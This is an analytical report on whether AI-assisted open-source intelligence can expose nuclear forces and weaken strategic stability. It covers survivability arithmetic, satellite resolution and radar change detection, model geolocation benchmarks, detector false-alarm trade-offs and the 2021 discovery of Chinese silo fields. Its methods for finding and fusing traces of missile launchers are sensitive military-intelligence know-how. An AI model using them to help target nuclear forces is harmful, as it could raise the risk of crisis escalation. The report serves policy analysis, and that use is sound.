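# How AI-driven open-source intelligence could erode military secrecy and strategic stability

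## What military secrecy protects and what strategic stability means

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence made from data that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy, such as commercial satellite images, social media posts, ship-tracking signals and trade records. Journalists, academics, private companies and spy agencies all produce it. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this data faster and cheaper to search. Some writers on nuclear policy worry about what these searches could reveal, because nuclear-armed states keep some of their missiles safe by hiding them. If outsiders could find those missiles, an enemy might hope to destroy them in a surprise attack, and the state that owns them might fire early or build many more. Whether that could happen depends on which secrets open data can expose, for how long, and to whom.

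### Open sources and state sensors

*The INT of First Resort*, the 2024–2026 strategy of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the official American definition of OSINT as intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. *Responding to OSINT* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), shows the range of sources, including broadcasts, newspapers, forums, the timestamps and location data attached to posts, satellite images, ship and aircraft tracking, company filings, and shipping documents showing who supplied what to whom.

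States also collect intelligence by means that nobody else has. They run agents, intercept communications, and operate satellites, aircraft and undersea microphones. Governments use their own satellites and other sensors to check whether the other side is complying with arms control treaties, which call these systems "national technical means." The American intelligence budget was $101.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to CSIS.

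The boundary between open-source and other intelligence is not always clear. *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (Pulju, 2024) cites the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's 2001 argument that, textual sources aside, OSINT differs from the other disciplines only in not being clandestine. A commercial satellite and a spy satellite may photograph the same truck, but more people can get the commercial image. An agency that buys that image is also doing OSINT. If it then matches the image with an intercepted radio call, the result is no longer open-source, and a private analyst could not have reached it. Claims that "satellites and AI" can find a missile often leave out whether the data are all open-source.

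Governments relied on open sources long before AI. According to articles from 1958 and 1963 in the CIA's in-house journal, summarised by Pulju, open sources provided most of what American intelligence knew about Soviet military doctrine and weapons programs. When China's army abolished rank insignia during the Cultural Revolution, analysts identified officers by counting their uniform pockets. At a 2024 meeting of practitioners, one American official thought OSINT could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of the country's intelligence requirements, and another said perhaps 80. But these percentages give every requirement equal weight, so the position of a single submarine might count as just one among thousands.

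### Five kinds of secret

*Classification of Military Operations Information*, a chapter from a handbook on government secrecy, reproduces part of the Pentagon's 1986 guidance on what to classify. The excerpt covers deployment plans, the coordinates of selected sites, performance data, weaknesses, and the number, type and location of units. Most of this fits under five headings, which differ greatly in how long a discovery remains useful to an opponent.

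| What the owner hides | Example | How long a discovery stays useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a thing exists | A missile silo | Decades, because the silo cannot move |
| What it can do | The range or accuracy of a missile | Years, until the owner modifies or replaces it |
| How many there are | Warheads in a stockpile | Months to years, at the pace of building and dismantling |
| Where it is now | A missile launcher on the road | Minutes, once it drives off |
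| What its owner intends | The date of an attack | Until the owner changes the plan or carries it out |

A silo is a reinforced underground tube that stores and launches a ballistic missile. Because silos don't move, an analyst can spend a month checking a suspected one and the finding will be almost as useful as before. This is part of why private researchers could learn so much about the Chinese silo fields they spotted in 2021. An image may still not show whether a silo contains a missile.

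A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. If one leaves a known spot at 40 kilometres an hour, after 15 minutes it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour the circle covers about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink the real search area, but it still grows roughly with the square of the delay, so a picture that reaches an analyst after an hour leaves roughly 16 times as much area to search as one that arrives after 15 minutes. This is why detection, which means seeing a target once, is distinguished from tracking, which means knowing where it is continuously until a weapon could arrive. A missile submarine, which carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, poses the same problem underwater.

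Intentions are also perishable because planners can change them. In 1945 the physicist Louis Ridenour separated operational secrets from scientific ones, and *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, from the same handbook, builds on his distinction. The time and place of the Normandy landings took only a few words to state, and planners could have changed them at nearly the last moment. No German scientist could have worked them out in a laboratory. The critical mass of uranium is a fact of nature, so a government that keeps it secret only forces others to measure it themselves. Open-source analysis of intentions falls somewhere between these cases. Analysts cannot observe a decision directly, but they can infer a plan, sometimes wrongly, from visible preparations such as fuel trucks and field hospitals.

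A weapon cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long describe the choice between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that the enemy does not develop a countermeasure. The Pentagon's classification principles reflect a similar compromise, that the adversary should know in some detail what American forces can do but not how they do it. Outsiders can sometimes estimate secret numbers accurately. When the government disclosed in 2010 that the American stockpile held 5,113 warheads, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists had already estimated it at 5,100, as their colleague Matt Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky*.

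Losing military secrecy does not always endanger peace, because secrecy can itself lead to war. The historian Ben-Ami Shillony argues in *Pacific War intelligence failures* that a state that hides its strength and plans gains surprise and wins battles but may bring on the war it wanted to avoid. The case for hiding the location of nuclear weapons is much stronger, because weapons an enemy cannot find can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

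### How a nuclear force survives an attack

In 1958 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, objected to measuring deterrence by counting bombers and bombs, because even a large force might deter nobody if the enemy could destroy it on the ground. He wrote in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence means "being able to strike back in spite of" an attack. Nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack is now called a second strike. Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons outlast a first strike to retaliate, and counterforce is an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

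In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press (2023) describes a long disagreement over how much retaliatory capability is enough to deter an attack. Optimists think that even a small chance of losing a city or two will stop a rational attacker. Pessimists want retaliation to be assured, even against a desperate enemy in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear-armed states have sided with the pessimists on their own arsenals. Press also explains that the defender starts with an advantage because nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, so destructive that the attacker must destroy nearly all of them, and hard to intercept once launched.

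In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three ways to protect a nuclear force. A state can harden it by putting weapons in silos and bunkers that withstand nearby explosions, conceal it by hiding weapons or moving them around, or make it redundant by having many weapons, preferably of several types. Lieber and Press think better accuracy and better sensors are making hardening and concealment less effective, and their argument has shaped much of the later debate.

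How many launchers survive an attack depends on their number, concealment and hardening. If a country has *N* launchers, and the attacker locates a fraction *f* of them and destroys a fraction *k* of those it locates, then on average *N*(1 − *fk*) survive. Building more launchers raises *N*, concealing them lowers *f* and hardening them lowers *k*. With 100 launchers and both fractions at 90 percent, an average of 19 survive. If the attacker locates only half, 55 survive.

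An attacker who cannot accept any retaliation cares more about the chance of destroying every launcher than about the average result. If both fractions rise to 99 percent and each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the attacker destroys all 100 launchers only about 13 percent of the time. Against a force of ten, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time, so exposure should worry a small nuclear power more than a large one. The assumption of independence is the weak point of this calculation, because one broken code might reveal every launcher at once, while a good decoy might protect them all.

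For mobile forces, *f* must be the fraction the attacker is currently tracking, because a launcher seen yesterday may have moved. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that counterforce is currently ineffective largely because the attacker must find launchers or submarines and then follow them long enough for a weapon to arrive. They say AI could in principle help with both tasks, but warn that a disarming strike needs the information in real time.

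### First-strike and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has no settled definition. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, notes that people use the term for anything from the absence of incentives to fire first to a generally peaceful world. The narrow sense, in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or feels compelled to race for more arms, is the useful one for a question about secrecy. The two superpowers adopted a similar definition in their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), which aimed for agreements that would improve survivability and remove incentives for a first strike.

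*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which, during a crisis, neither side thinks its rival has a motive to attack first. The RAND study compared the harm a country would expect from striking first with the harm it would expect from waiting and perhaps being hit. In a simplified version, let *A* be the damage a country expects if it attacks first and suffers whatever retaliation survives, let *B* be the damage if the enemy attacks first, and let *p* be the probability that the enemy is about to attack. If a country that waits suffers no damage when no attack comes, striking first looks better once *p* exceeds *A*/*B*. When retaliation would be nearly as bad as being attacked, say 90 against 100, leaders would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming. If they could locate most of the enemy's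 launchers and cut *A* to 20, they would need to be only a little more than 20 percent sure. The enemy can make the same calculation and grow more nervous, which gives the first side more reason to expect an attack.

Soviet planning in the 1960s is an example of such instability. According to Acton, it relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, partly because Moscow was convinced that Washington also planned to pre-empt. Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, reasoned in a passage that the Hudson Institute quotes that a country whose forces are safe can hold back, and that its enemy, knowing this, has less need to be trigger-happy. A state may therefore benefit when its rival's missiles are well hidden.

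Acton warns against relying too heavily on such calculations. They leave out panic, bad advice and misread signals, and none of this matters until political conflict has brought two states close to war. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike. Exposing a missile force could therefore be dangerous even if nobody believes a perfect first strike is possible.

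Arms-race stability is a long-term condition in which states see no need to enlarge or improve their arsenals out of worry that an opponent would gain by striking first in a crisis. It failed in 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited long-range force until he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Concern for the survival of his forces seems to have been important in his decision to order a major build-up. Kent and colleagues add that the size of an arsenal affects stability less than its type and basing, so cutting numbers alone can reduce stability.

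Governments do not always want stability in this sense, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling did the most to develop. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling, points out that the United States sought mutual vulnerability with the Soviet Union but also looked for ways to use nuclear threats on behalf of allies such as West Germany. A government with similar aims may see a rival's exposed launchers as an opportunity.

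### The argument in five premises

The fear about AI and military secrecy takes several forms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of competing to build AI with general human-level abilities, argues that AI-based intelligence operations may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate. This would make preventive strikes more feasible and move nuclear powers closer to hair-trigger alert, ready to launch on ambiguous signs of attack. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* (2026) describes a threat to mobile missiles from optical images combined with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a form of radar imaging from a moving satellite or aircraft that works at night and through cloud. In Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* (2026), Igor Morić of Princeton University warns that up-to-the-minute American knowledge of China's mobile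 launchers could undermine China's ability to retaliate.

Morić's example involves knowledge held by a superpower, and the 2025 paper is also about intelligence operations in general. An argument about open sources has to establish more, and it needs five premises to do so.

1. **Secret military activity leaves traces in open data.** Builders disturb the ground, procurement offices buy parts, and soldiers post photographs.
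2. **AI can find and combine those traces at scale.** This includes change detection, which compares images of one place from different dates to find what has altered, and fusion, which combines several kinds of data about the same object or event to reach a conclusion that none supports alone.
3. **It does so accurately and fast enough to expose secrets that matter.** Accuracy includes keeping down false alarms, meaning reports of a target where there is none. Speed depends partly on revisit time, the interval between two looks at the same place by a satellite or constellation.
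4. **Exposure makes nuclear forces vulnerable or crises worse.** Either would be enough. A published image of troops near a border might inflame a crisis without helping anyone to destroy a missile.
5. **The exposed side cannot cheaply restore concealment.** "Cheaply" is relative to what the searcher must then spend. If a tarpaulin or a change of route costs its owner less than it costs the other side to see through it, the hider can keep up.

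The argument needs all five premises to hold for the same secret and the same observer. Evidence that a hobbyist can find a silo bears on the first three premises for fixed targets, but it reveals little about a launcher that will have moved before the picture arrives. If a superpower followed that launcher with its own radar satellites, that would not show that anyone else could do it with purchased data.

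## How AI combines satellite images, social media and trade records

The second and third premises are that AI can find and combine traces of military activity, and that it can do so accurately and fast. Analysts long did this work by hand. They collected images, posts and records, picked out an object of interest, worked out where it was, linked it to other records about it, and checked the result. AI can now help with every step, but researchers have measured its performance much more thoroughly at some steps than at others.

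### What commercial satellites can see

The resolution of an optical satellite is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of 3.7 metres, a vehicle 15 metres long and 3 metres wide is about four pixels long and one wide. At 50 centimetres it fills about 180 pixels, and at 25 centimetres about 720. Korda recalls that around 2010 the best affordable images from most companies had a resolution of about a metre, which would show an aircraft on a runway but not its type. Several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better.

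Sharper cameras usually cover less ground. The French Pléiades satellites photograph a strip 20 kilometres wide at 50-centimetre resolution, while one Chinese Jilin satellite covers 135 kilometres at 4-metre resolution. So an analyst who doesn't know where to look often starts with coarse images, then orders sharp ones of the places that seem interesting.

Revisit time, the gap between images of the same place, has fallen because companies now launch many small satellites instead of a few large ones. *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification* (Morić, 2022) is the most thorough public survey. It catalogues 300 optical and radar systems that were operating in September 2021, had a resolution of 5 metres or better, and sold or gave images to the public. Morić simulated them as one combined constellation and found that it could have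 imaged the suspected missile fields in China every few hours, sharply enough to show new construction and the loading of missiles. Slides from Princeton's Program on Science & Global Security, where Morić works, put the average revisit time in the northern hemisphere at under six hours for optical images and under two hours for radar, at 5 metres.

No customer can order images from that combined constellation through a single service, because its satellites belong to companies and governments in the United States, China, Russia and many other countries. Some of these owners would presumably refuse to photograph their own country's missiles. A resolution of 5 metres is also too coarse to identify a vehicle, and a launcher could drive 80 kilometres in the two hours between radar passes.

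Coverage has improved since 2021, but it is less clear by how much. According to the online supplement to Morić's survey, the American company Planet photographed all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of about 3.7 metres. Korda writes that companies with large fleets can now image the entire globe daily at 50 centimetres, which would mean about 55 times as many pixels per square kilometre. At that resolution, one day's images of the world's land would contain about 600 trillion pixels. People could look at only a tiny part of that, which is the main reason to use software to screen the images first.

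Most of these satellites cross any given place at the same solar time each day. Shadows then fall the same way in every picture, which makes it easier for software to compare pictures from different dates. The regular timing also makes the passes easier for someone on the ground to predict.

SAR works at night and through cloud. A radar small enough to fit on a satellite would normally produce a very blurred picture, so a SAR satellite sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes as though a single antenna as long as that stretch of orbit had received them. The Princeton slides list commercial SAR resolutions of 1 metre for the Finnish company ICEYE, 50 centimetres for Capella and 25 centimetres for Umbra. These figures apply to stationary scenes, and following a moving vehicle by radar is a different and harder task.

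Radar also allows a very sensitive form of change detection. Each echo has a strength and a phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives back. Phase depends on the exact arrangement of stones, soil and metal within a pixel. Coherent change detection compares two radar images taken from almost the same point in space on different dates. For each small patch of ground, the software computes the coherence

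γ = |Σ *ab*\*| / √(Σ|*a*|² · Σ|*b*|²)

where *a* and *b* are the echoes from the same pixel on the two dates, written as complex numbers, and *b*\* is the complex conjugate of *b*. A value near 1 means that the surface has hardly changed. If a heavy truck has driven across gravel, the stones have shifted and the value drops, even where an ordinary photograph looks the same. Korda gives the example of a road into a military facility. The optical image showed only that the road existed, while the radar comparison showed that vehicles or builders had disturbed it between the two dates.

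The method works best on bare, dry ground, because rain, snow and wind-blown vegetation also lower coherence. It can't identify the vehicle or determine the hour it passed. Both images must be taken from nearly the same position, so an analyst can't pair images from just any two radar satellites, and usable pairs are less frequent than individual radar images.

### Recognising objects

An object detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples, such as a few thousand images marked "launcher" or "no launcher". It moves a window across a satellite image, scores each position, and reports a target wherever the score exceeds a threshold set by a person. Lowering the threshold helps it find more of the real targets but also makes it report more false ones. Recall is the share of real targets it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

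A network that classifies test images accurately can still produce many false alarms when it searches a large area. In an early University of Missouri experiment, reported in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of 94 Chinese air-defence sites, which they flipped, rotated and shifted to make almost 900,000 training images. It classified 98.2 percent of test images correctly. They then ran it over 88,643 square kilometres of south-eastern China, cut into 19.7 million overlapping squares. It flagged only about one square in 2,100, but that still left 2,079 candidate locations for 16 real sites.

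After about 13 hours of computing, four novices reviewed the candidates in an average of 42 minutes. They were about as accurate as three more experienced analysts who had searched the same area by eye for about 60 hours each. A follow-up, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), combined detections of a site's separate components, on the reasoning that several parts in the right arrangement are better evidence than one.

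Air-defence sites are relatively easy for a model to detect because they stay in place and many have launch pads in a recognisable ring. When a state builds something new, there are no labelled examples to train a model on. One alternative is to train a model without labels and have it flag anything unusual. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) describes one such system, which searches Planet's near-daily images for fire damage. It prioritises finding damaged areas over avoiding false alarms, while still aiming to keep false alarms manageable. That is sensible for alerting aid workers, but would be riskier for someone deciding whether a neighbouring state had moved its missiles.

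### Placing a photograph on the map

A photograph on social media may show a missile convoy but not its location. Most platforms strip out the location data that a phone records, so analysts rely on the picture itself. They use road markings, vegetation, architecture and the script on signs to narrow down the region. They then search satellite or street-level images for distinctive features in the photograph, such as a bend in a road beside a water tower. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, are now good at narrowing down the region.

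*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of how well AI models can work out where a street image was taken. It tested 23 models on 282 tasks in an offline copy of Google Street View, where they could turn, zoom and move along the road but not search the web. Some of the tasks came from world championship rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a street image. Each guess earns up to 5,000 points, depending on how close it is. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, the score for a guess 207 kilometres off. The better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770, the score for a guess 70 kilometres off.

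The comparison is uneven because the players had one minute and a map, the models had up to 40 steps and no map, and taking the better of two guesses inflates the human scores. When the researchers removed the ability to move, Opus 4.8 no longer spent steps wandering, and its score rose to 4,646 points, equivalent to an error of about 110 kilometres. Many of the weaker models' zeros came from running out of steps or declining to guess. The 23 models tested did not include the strongest available at the end of 2026, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

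A different test, *GeoAgent* (2026), seems to point the other way. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of only 5 kilometres, against 996 for the human reference. The humans named the right city only 7 percent of the time, so they were presumably far less skilled than championship finalists. Gemini's mean error was much higher than its median, at over 900 kilometres, which means that its guesses were often very close but sometimes on the wrong continent. An earlier benchmark, *Where on Earth?* (2025), used 810 images and let 13 models search the web. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an average accuracy of 56 percent.

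For military purposes, the level of detail matters more than the ranking. The five models that were best at naming places in GeoGuesser Bench identified the country in 82 to 89 percent of cases but the street in only 27 to 46 percent. A guess within 5 kilometres leaves about 80 square kilometres to compare with satellite images, which an analyst could do in an afternoon, while a guess within 207 kilometres leaves about 135,000 square kilometres. The benchmark also has few or no locations in mainland China and much of Russia, because Street View hardly covers them. Models may well do worse there, since less street-level imagery exists to learn from or check against.

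Checking a claimed location is a separate skill, and the models researchers have tested are poor at it. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed five models street photographs from 30 cities and asked whether each was taken within 150 metres of a named place. They scored the answers with *d*′, which compares how often a judge accepts true claims with how often it accepts false ones. All five models scored below 1, the score of an unbiased judge that accepts 69 percent of true claims and 31 percent of false ones. The models were usually confident when they accepted a false claim, giving a probability of at least 80 percent in 84 percent of cases.

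The same researchers gave the models a true but vague hint, such as a landmark the photographer had been near. If the picture contained few clues, the models tended to repeat the hint as their answer. So if an anonymous account posts a blurred photograph of a launcher captioned with a place name, a model that "confirms" the place may only be repeating the caption.

### Matching companies across shipping and customs records

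Trade records pose a different problem because the same company often appears under different names. A Chinese manufacturer might be listed in a company register in Chinese characters, on a shipping document in a romanised spelling, and on a customs form under an English translation that resembles the names of many other firms. Ships also change names and flags, but each hull normally keeps its International Maritime Organization number for life.

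Record linkage software first puts names into a standard form, for example by treating "Co., Ltd." and "Company Limited" as the same. Comparing every pair of records would take too long, so the software compares only records that share something, such as a city or the first part of a name. Language models help here because they can match names that mean the same thing but are worded differently in different languages. The software then scores each remaining pair based on how much more often records of the same company agree on a given detail than records of different companies do.

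A made-up example shows how the evidence combines. Suppose that one in a million pairs of records refers to the same company. A close match between names occurs in 80 percent of true pairs and 0.1 percent of false ones, so it multiplies the odds by 800. A shared city occurs in 95 percent of true pairs and 5 percent of false ones, so it multiplies the odds by 19. Together, these two matches raise the probability that the companies are the same to only about 1.5 percent. If a shared telephone number occurs in 90 percent of true pairs and one in 10,000 false ones, it multiplies the odds by another 9,000 and raises the probability to about 99 percent.

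Multiplying in this way assumes that the clues are independent. One agent may register hundreds of unrelated companies at the same address with the same telephone number, and software that counted the address and the number as separate clues would wrongly link those companies. Analysts usually store accepted links as a graph, with companies, people, ships and addresses as points and documented relationships as lines between them. One wrong link can then connect two large, unrelated networks, so a careful analyst keeps the source document for every link.

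### What a second source adds

Fusion is most useful when a disagreement between two sources reveals something. Ships above a certain size must broadcast their identity and position, so if a radar image shows a large ship where nobody is broadcasting, that ship has probably switched off its transmitter. Fusion also helps when targets are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false reports, a problem the Missouri team encountered.

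As an illustration, suppose that 100 mobile launchers are scattered over a region of one million square kilometres, which software divides into a million tiles of one square kilometre each. A detector finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the empty tiles. It reports 95 launchers correctly, along with about 1,000 tiles that contain nothing. Only about 9 percent of its reports are right. In general, if a fraction *π* of tiles contains a target, and the detector has recall *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of its reports that are right is

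*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

With *π* at one in 10,000, even a tiny *f* dominates the result.

If a second, independent source confirms 80 percent of the true reports and 1 percent of the false ones, 76 real launchers and 10 false reports remain, so about 88 percent of the remaining reports are right. But the list now omits 24 launchers, five that the detector missed and 19 that the second source did not confirm. The table adds three variations on this invented case.

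| Rule for reporting a launcher | Real launchers reported | False reports | Share of reports that are right | Launchers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% | 5 |
| Detector, and an independent second source confirms | 76 | 10 | 88% | 24 |
| Either source reports it, with both searching every tile | 99 | about 11,000 | under 1% | 1 |
| Both agree, but the second source also accepts half of the false reports | 76 | about 500 | 13% | 24 |
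| Both agree, but the second source has a *d*′ of only 1 | 66 | about 310 | 18% | 34 |

A journalist who wants to publish only what is true should require both sources to agree. Someone planning to destroy the whole force needs to avoid missing launchers, because 24 surviving launchers could retaliate, but accepting a detection from either source produces 11,000 places to attack. Better sensors would reduce both missed launchers and false detections, but for any given pair of sources, reducing one still increases the other.

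The fourth row shows what happens when sources are not independent. If the detector mistakes logging trucks for launchers, a second satellite seeing the same long, dark shapes will probably make the same mistake. Decoys would have a similar effect, since their builders want to fool every sensor at once. Ten social media accounts that repost one photograph are one source, and two models that learned from the same images may share the same blind spots. Sara Al-Sayed, a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, studies how bias in training data might affect the way analysts interpret images of nuclear forces. More mundanely, an analyst may tell the second reader what the first one found, a situation Zhang and Wang tested with their hints.

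The last row uses a *d*′ of 1, slightly better than any of those five models achieved on street photographs. The second source in the original example would need a *d*′ of about 3.2. Results from checking city streets to within 150 metres don't transfer directly to confirming a launcher in a forest, but a match between a photograph and a claim from a general-purpose model adds much less evidence than people might suppose.

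### Agents that chain the steps

Until a few years ago, a person had to transfer the results from one of these tools to the next. A language-model agent can now do this itself. It works out what information is needed, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result and chooses the next call. An agent investigating a shipment might look up the exporter, find its other trading names, trace the movements of the ship that carried the goods and order a satellite image of the warehouse where the goods were delivered.

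*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of such systems and related methods, many of them about computer security. Many studies covered collection and analysis, but few dealt with verification. More than 20 raised concerns about invented facts, yet only one measured how often a complete OSINT system produced them. It found a rate of 4 percent, under favourable conditions that nobody else could reproduce. Researchers had tested the agents only in settings where no opponent planted false information, though a state hiding missiles would have every reason to plant it.

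The review also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 91 percent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, against an average of 72 percent for 30 human experts. In another, which copied the daily work of threat analysts, no model met the analysts' standard on the more complex tasks. Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, but without a shared benchmark nobody can say how much better they are at an entire investigation.

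Errors can accumulate when an AI agent works in several steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time and cannot catch its mistakes, it gets the whole chain right about 82 percent of the time. Real agents sometimes catch their own errors, which raises the figure, and sometimes build on them, which makes the final report more convincing but no more accurate. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that, for now, language models should collect and sort material while human analysts remain responsible for verification and the final judgement. That seems right for claims about nuclear forces, provided the analyst checks the original images and documents instead of reading only the agent's summary.

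### What intelligence agencies have adopted

The software has advanced faster than government has adopted it, at least in the United States. American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mostly on people who scan images by hand, according to *Sensing the Threat*, a paper by Shelby Pierson that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) released in August 2026. Pierson used to be director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images for the American government. She also argues that automated detection should become the default and that analysts should have to justify scanning by hand. SCSP campaigns for faster adoption of AI in national security, though Pierson writes in a personal capacity.

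Pierson attributes the delay mostly to institutions. Classification rules keep developers from getting the images they need to retrain their models. Under procurement rules, agencies approve a fixed version of the software, which then goes out of date. Analysts are personally answerable for judgements that may lead to military action and have little guidance on how far to trust a confidence score. Agencies also tend to treat commercial and open data as a supplement to secret sources, whereas Pierson would start with commercial and open data and then use classified material to verify what they suggest.

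Pierson calls the technology mature, but she supports this with examples, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven and the tracking of Russian forces in Ukraine, more than with error rates. Some of her evidence suggests that caution is reasonable. She notes that knowing an object is a tank may be enough for general analysis, but choosing targets can require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and models trained on old images may fail once an opponent modifies its equipment or changes its camouflage. Analysts who insist on checking a machine's report of a missile launcher may be resisting change, but they may also have calculated that nine in ten such reports could be wrong.

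Other countries appear to be moving faster. Pierson describes Chinese systems that automatically follow ships across the South China Sea by combining satellite images, ship broadcasts and coastal sensors. Pierson also describes Israeli units that use computer vision as a first pass before human review. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery* that Poland's military has hired a Polish company to supply software that automatically analyses SAR images.

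Private analysts face no procurement rules or classification barriers, but expertise and money still limit them. Korda, who does this work for a living, says that learning where to look and what to look for can take years, and that the images can be too expensive for individual researchers. AI may shorten the learning, but the cost of the images favours governments and large companies. Because every additional look adds to that cost, an outsider can far more easily afford to check a building site once a month than to watch a road network every hour.

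## Hidden missile silos and estimates of nuclear arsenals

Outsiders with small budgets can find missile silos because silos take months to build and never move. In 2021, two private research groups and a US Air Force institute found three silo fields in northern China, with room for about 320 missiles. This is the best evidence so far that open data can expose a secret nuclear project. However, the researchers found the silos by eye, and their images could not show how many missiles or warheads China had.

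### How analysts found the silos

In January 2019 the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported a desert exercise by a unit armed with the DF-26, a mobile missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres. The military television channel CCTV-7 had already shown the unit's launchers driving along highways and through mountain streams. Hans Kristensen, who directs nuclear research at the Federation of American Scientists, matched scenes from the programme with satellite images and located the convoy on a highway near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. Around it he found a training area of more than 1,000 square kilometres with over 100 launch pads, which he described in the federation's *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019).

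Later that year he noticed what looked like a new type of silo there, which he described in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen In Chinese Nuclear Missile*. Builders had put a roof over it early in construction and removed the roof in May 2019. By early 2021 he had counted at least 16 silos, and builders were covering the newest ones with tents or inflatable domes instead of sheds. The Federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* explains that he kept costs down by looking for new structures in free, low-resolution images from the European Sentinel satellites, which arrived every five days, and then examining those structures in expensive high-resolution images.

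The domes were an excellent marker. They resemble the covers over indoor tennis courts, and each occupies about 4,125 square metres, or roughly 460 pixels in an image with 3-metre resolution.

Jeffrey Lewis, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, said on the Arms Control Wonk podcast *Nuclear Silos in the Chinese Desert* (2021) that he and friends in Washington had heard similar rumours that China was building silos faster than outsiders realised. He suggested that Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate who had worked for him the previous summer, look for more sites like Jilantai. Eveleth searched Planet's 3-metre images for matching domes. The work was tedious, and Lewis recalled that Eveleth at one point divided Inner Mongolia into a grid and searched it block by block.

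Near Yumen, in Gansu province, Eveleth found about 120 construction sites spread over some 1,800 square kilometres, each about 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. A wind farm was nearby, so he and Lewis checked that the sites were not for turbines. Some images showed circular pits before the domes went up. Others showed what looked like control bunkers, each with trenches running to ten of the sites. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) also corrects their earlier statement that construction began after February 2021. Older images showed that it had started in March 2020, which they had overlooked.

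Others now knew what to look for. Korda found a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, when only 14 domes were standing. *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* describes how Roderick Lee of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute found a third in free Sentinel images.

| Field | Who disclosed it | When in 2021 | Silos, by early counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
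| Yumen | Middlebury Institute | Late June | About 120 |
| Hami | Federation of American Scientists | Late July | About 110 expected |
| Hanggin Banner, near Ordos | China Aerospace Studies Institute | Mid-August | About 40 by September, roughly 90 later |

People recognised the landscape on television, chose the dome as a marker, scanned the images and ruled out wind turbines. Software stored and displayed the images, but none of the finders credited an AI detector with any step. Lewis did not say where the rumours came from, but if they started with officials who had seen classified images, a state's sensors helped to guide the private analysts' search.

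Two political scientists wrote in Good Authority that US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, "all but confirmed" the second discovery on Twitter. In August its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, said that he usually had to pay people for such work and suggested that they keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile*. Richard had warned Congress about China's build-up and wanted money for new American weapons, so the finding was welcome to him. But his staff could also check it against classified images.

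### A broken secret or a shell game

The two political scientists think Strategic Command probably knew about the silos long before the public did. If so, the discovery made public what China and the American government had both kept secret, but gave American planners few new targets. It is strong evidence that open data can reveal a large building project, but much weaker evidence that such data can make a missile force more vulnerable to its main opponent.

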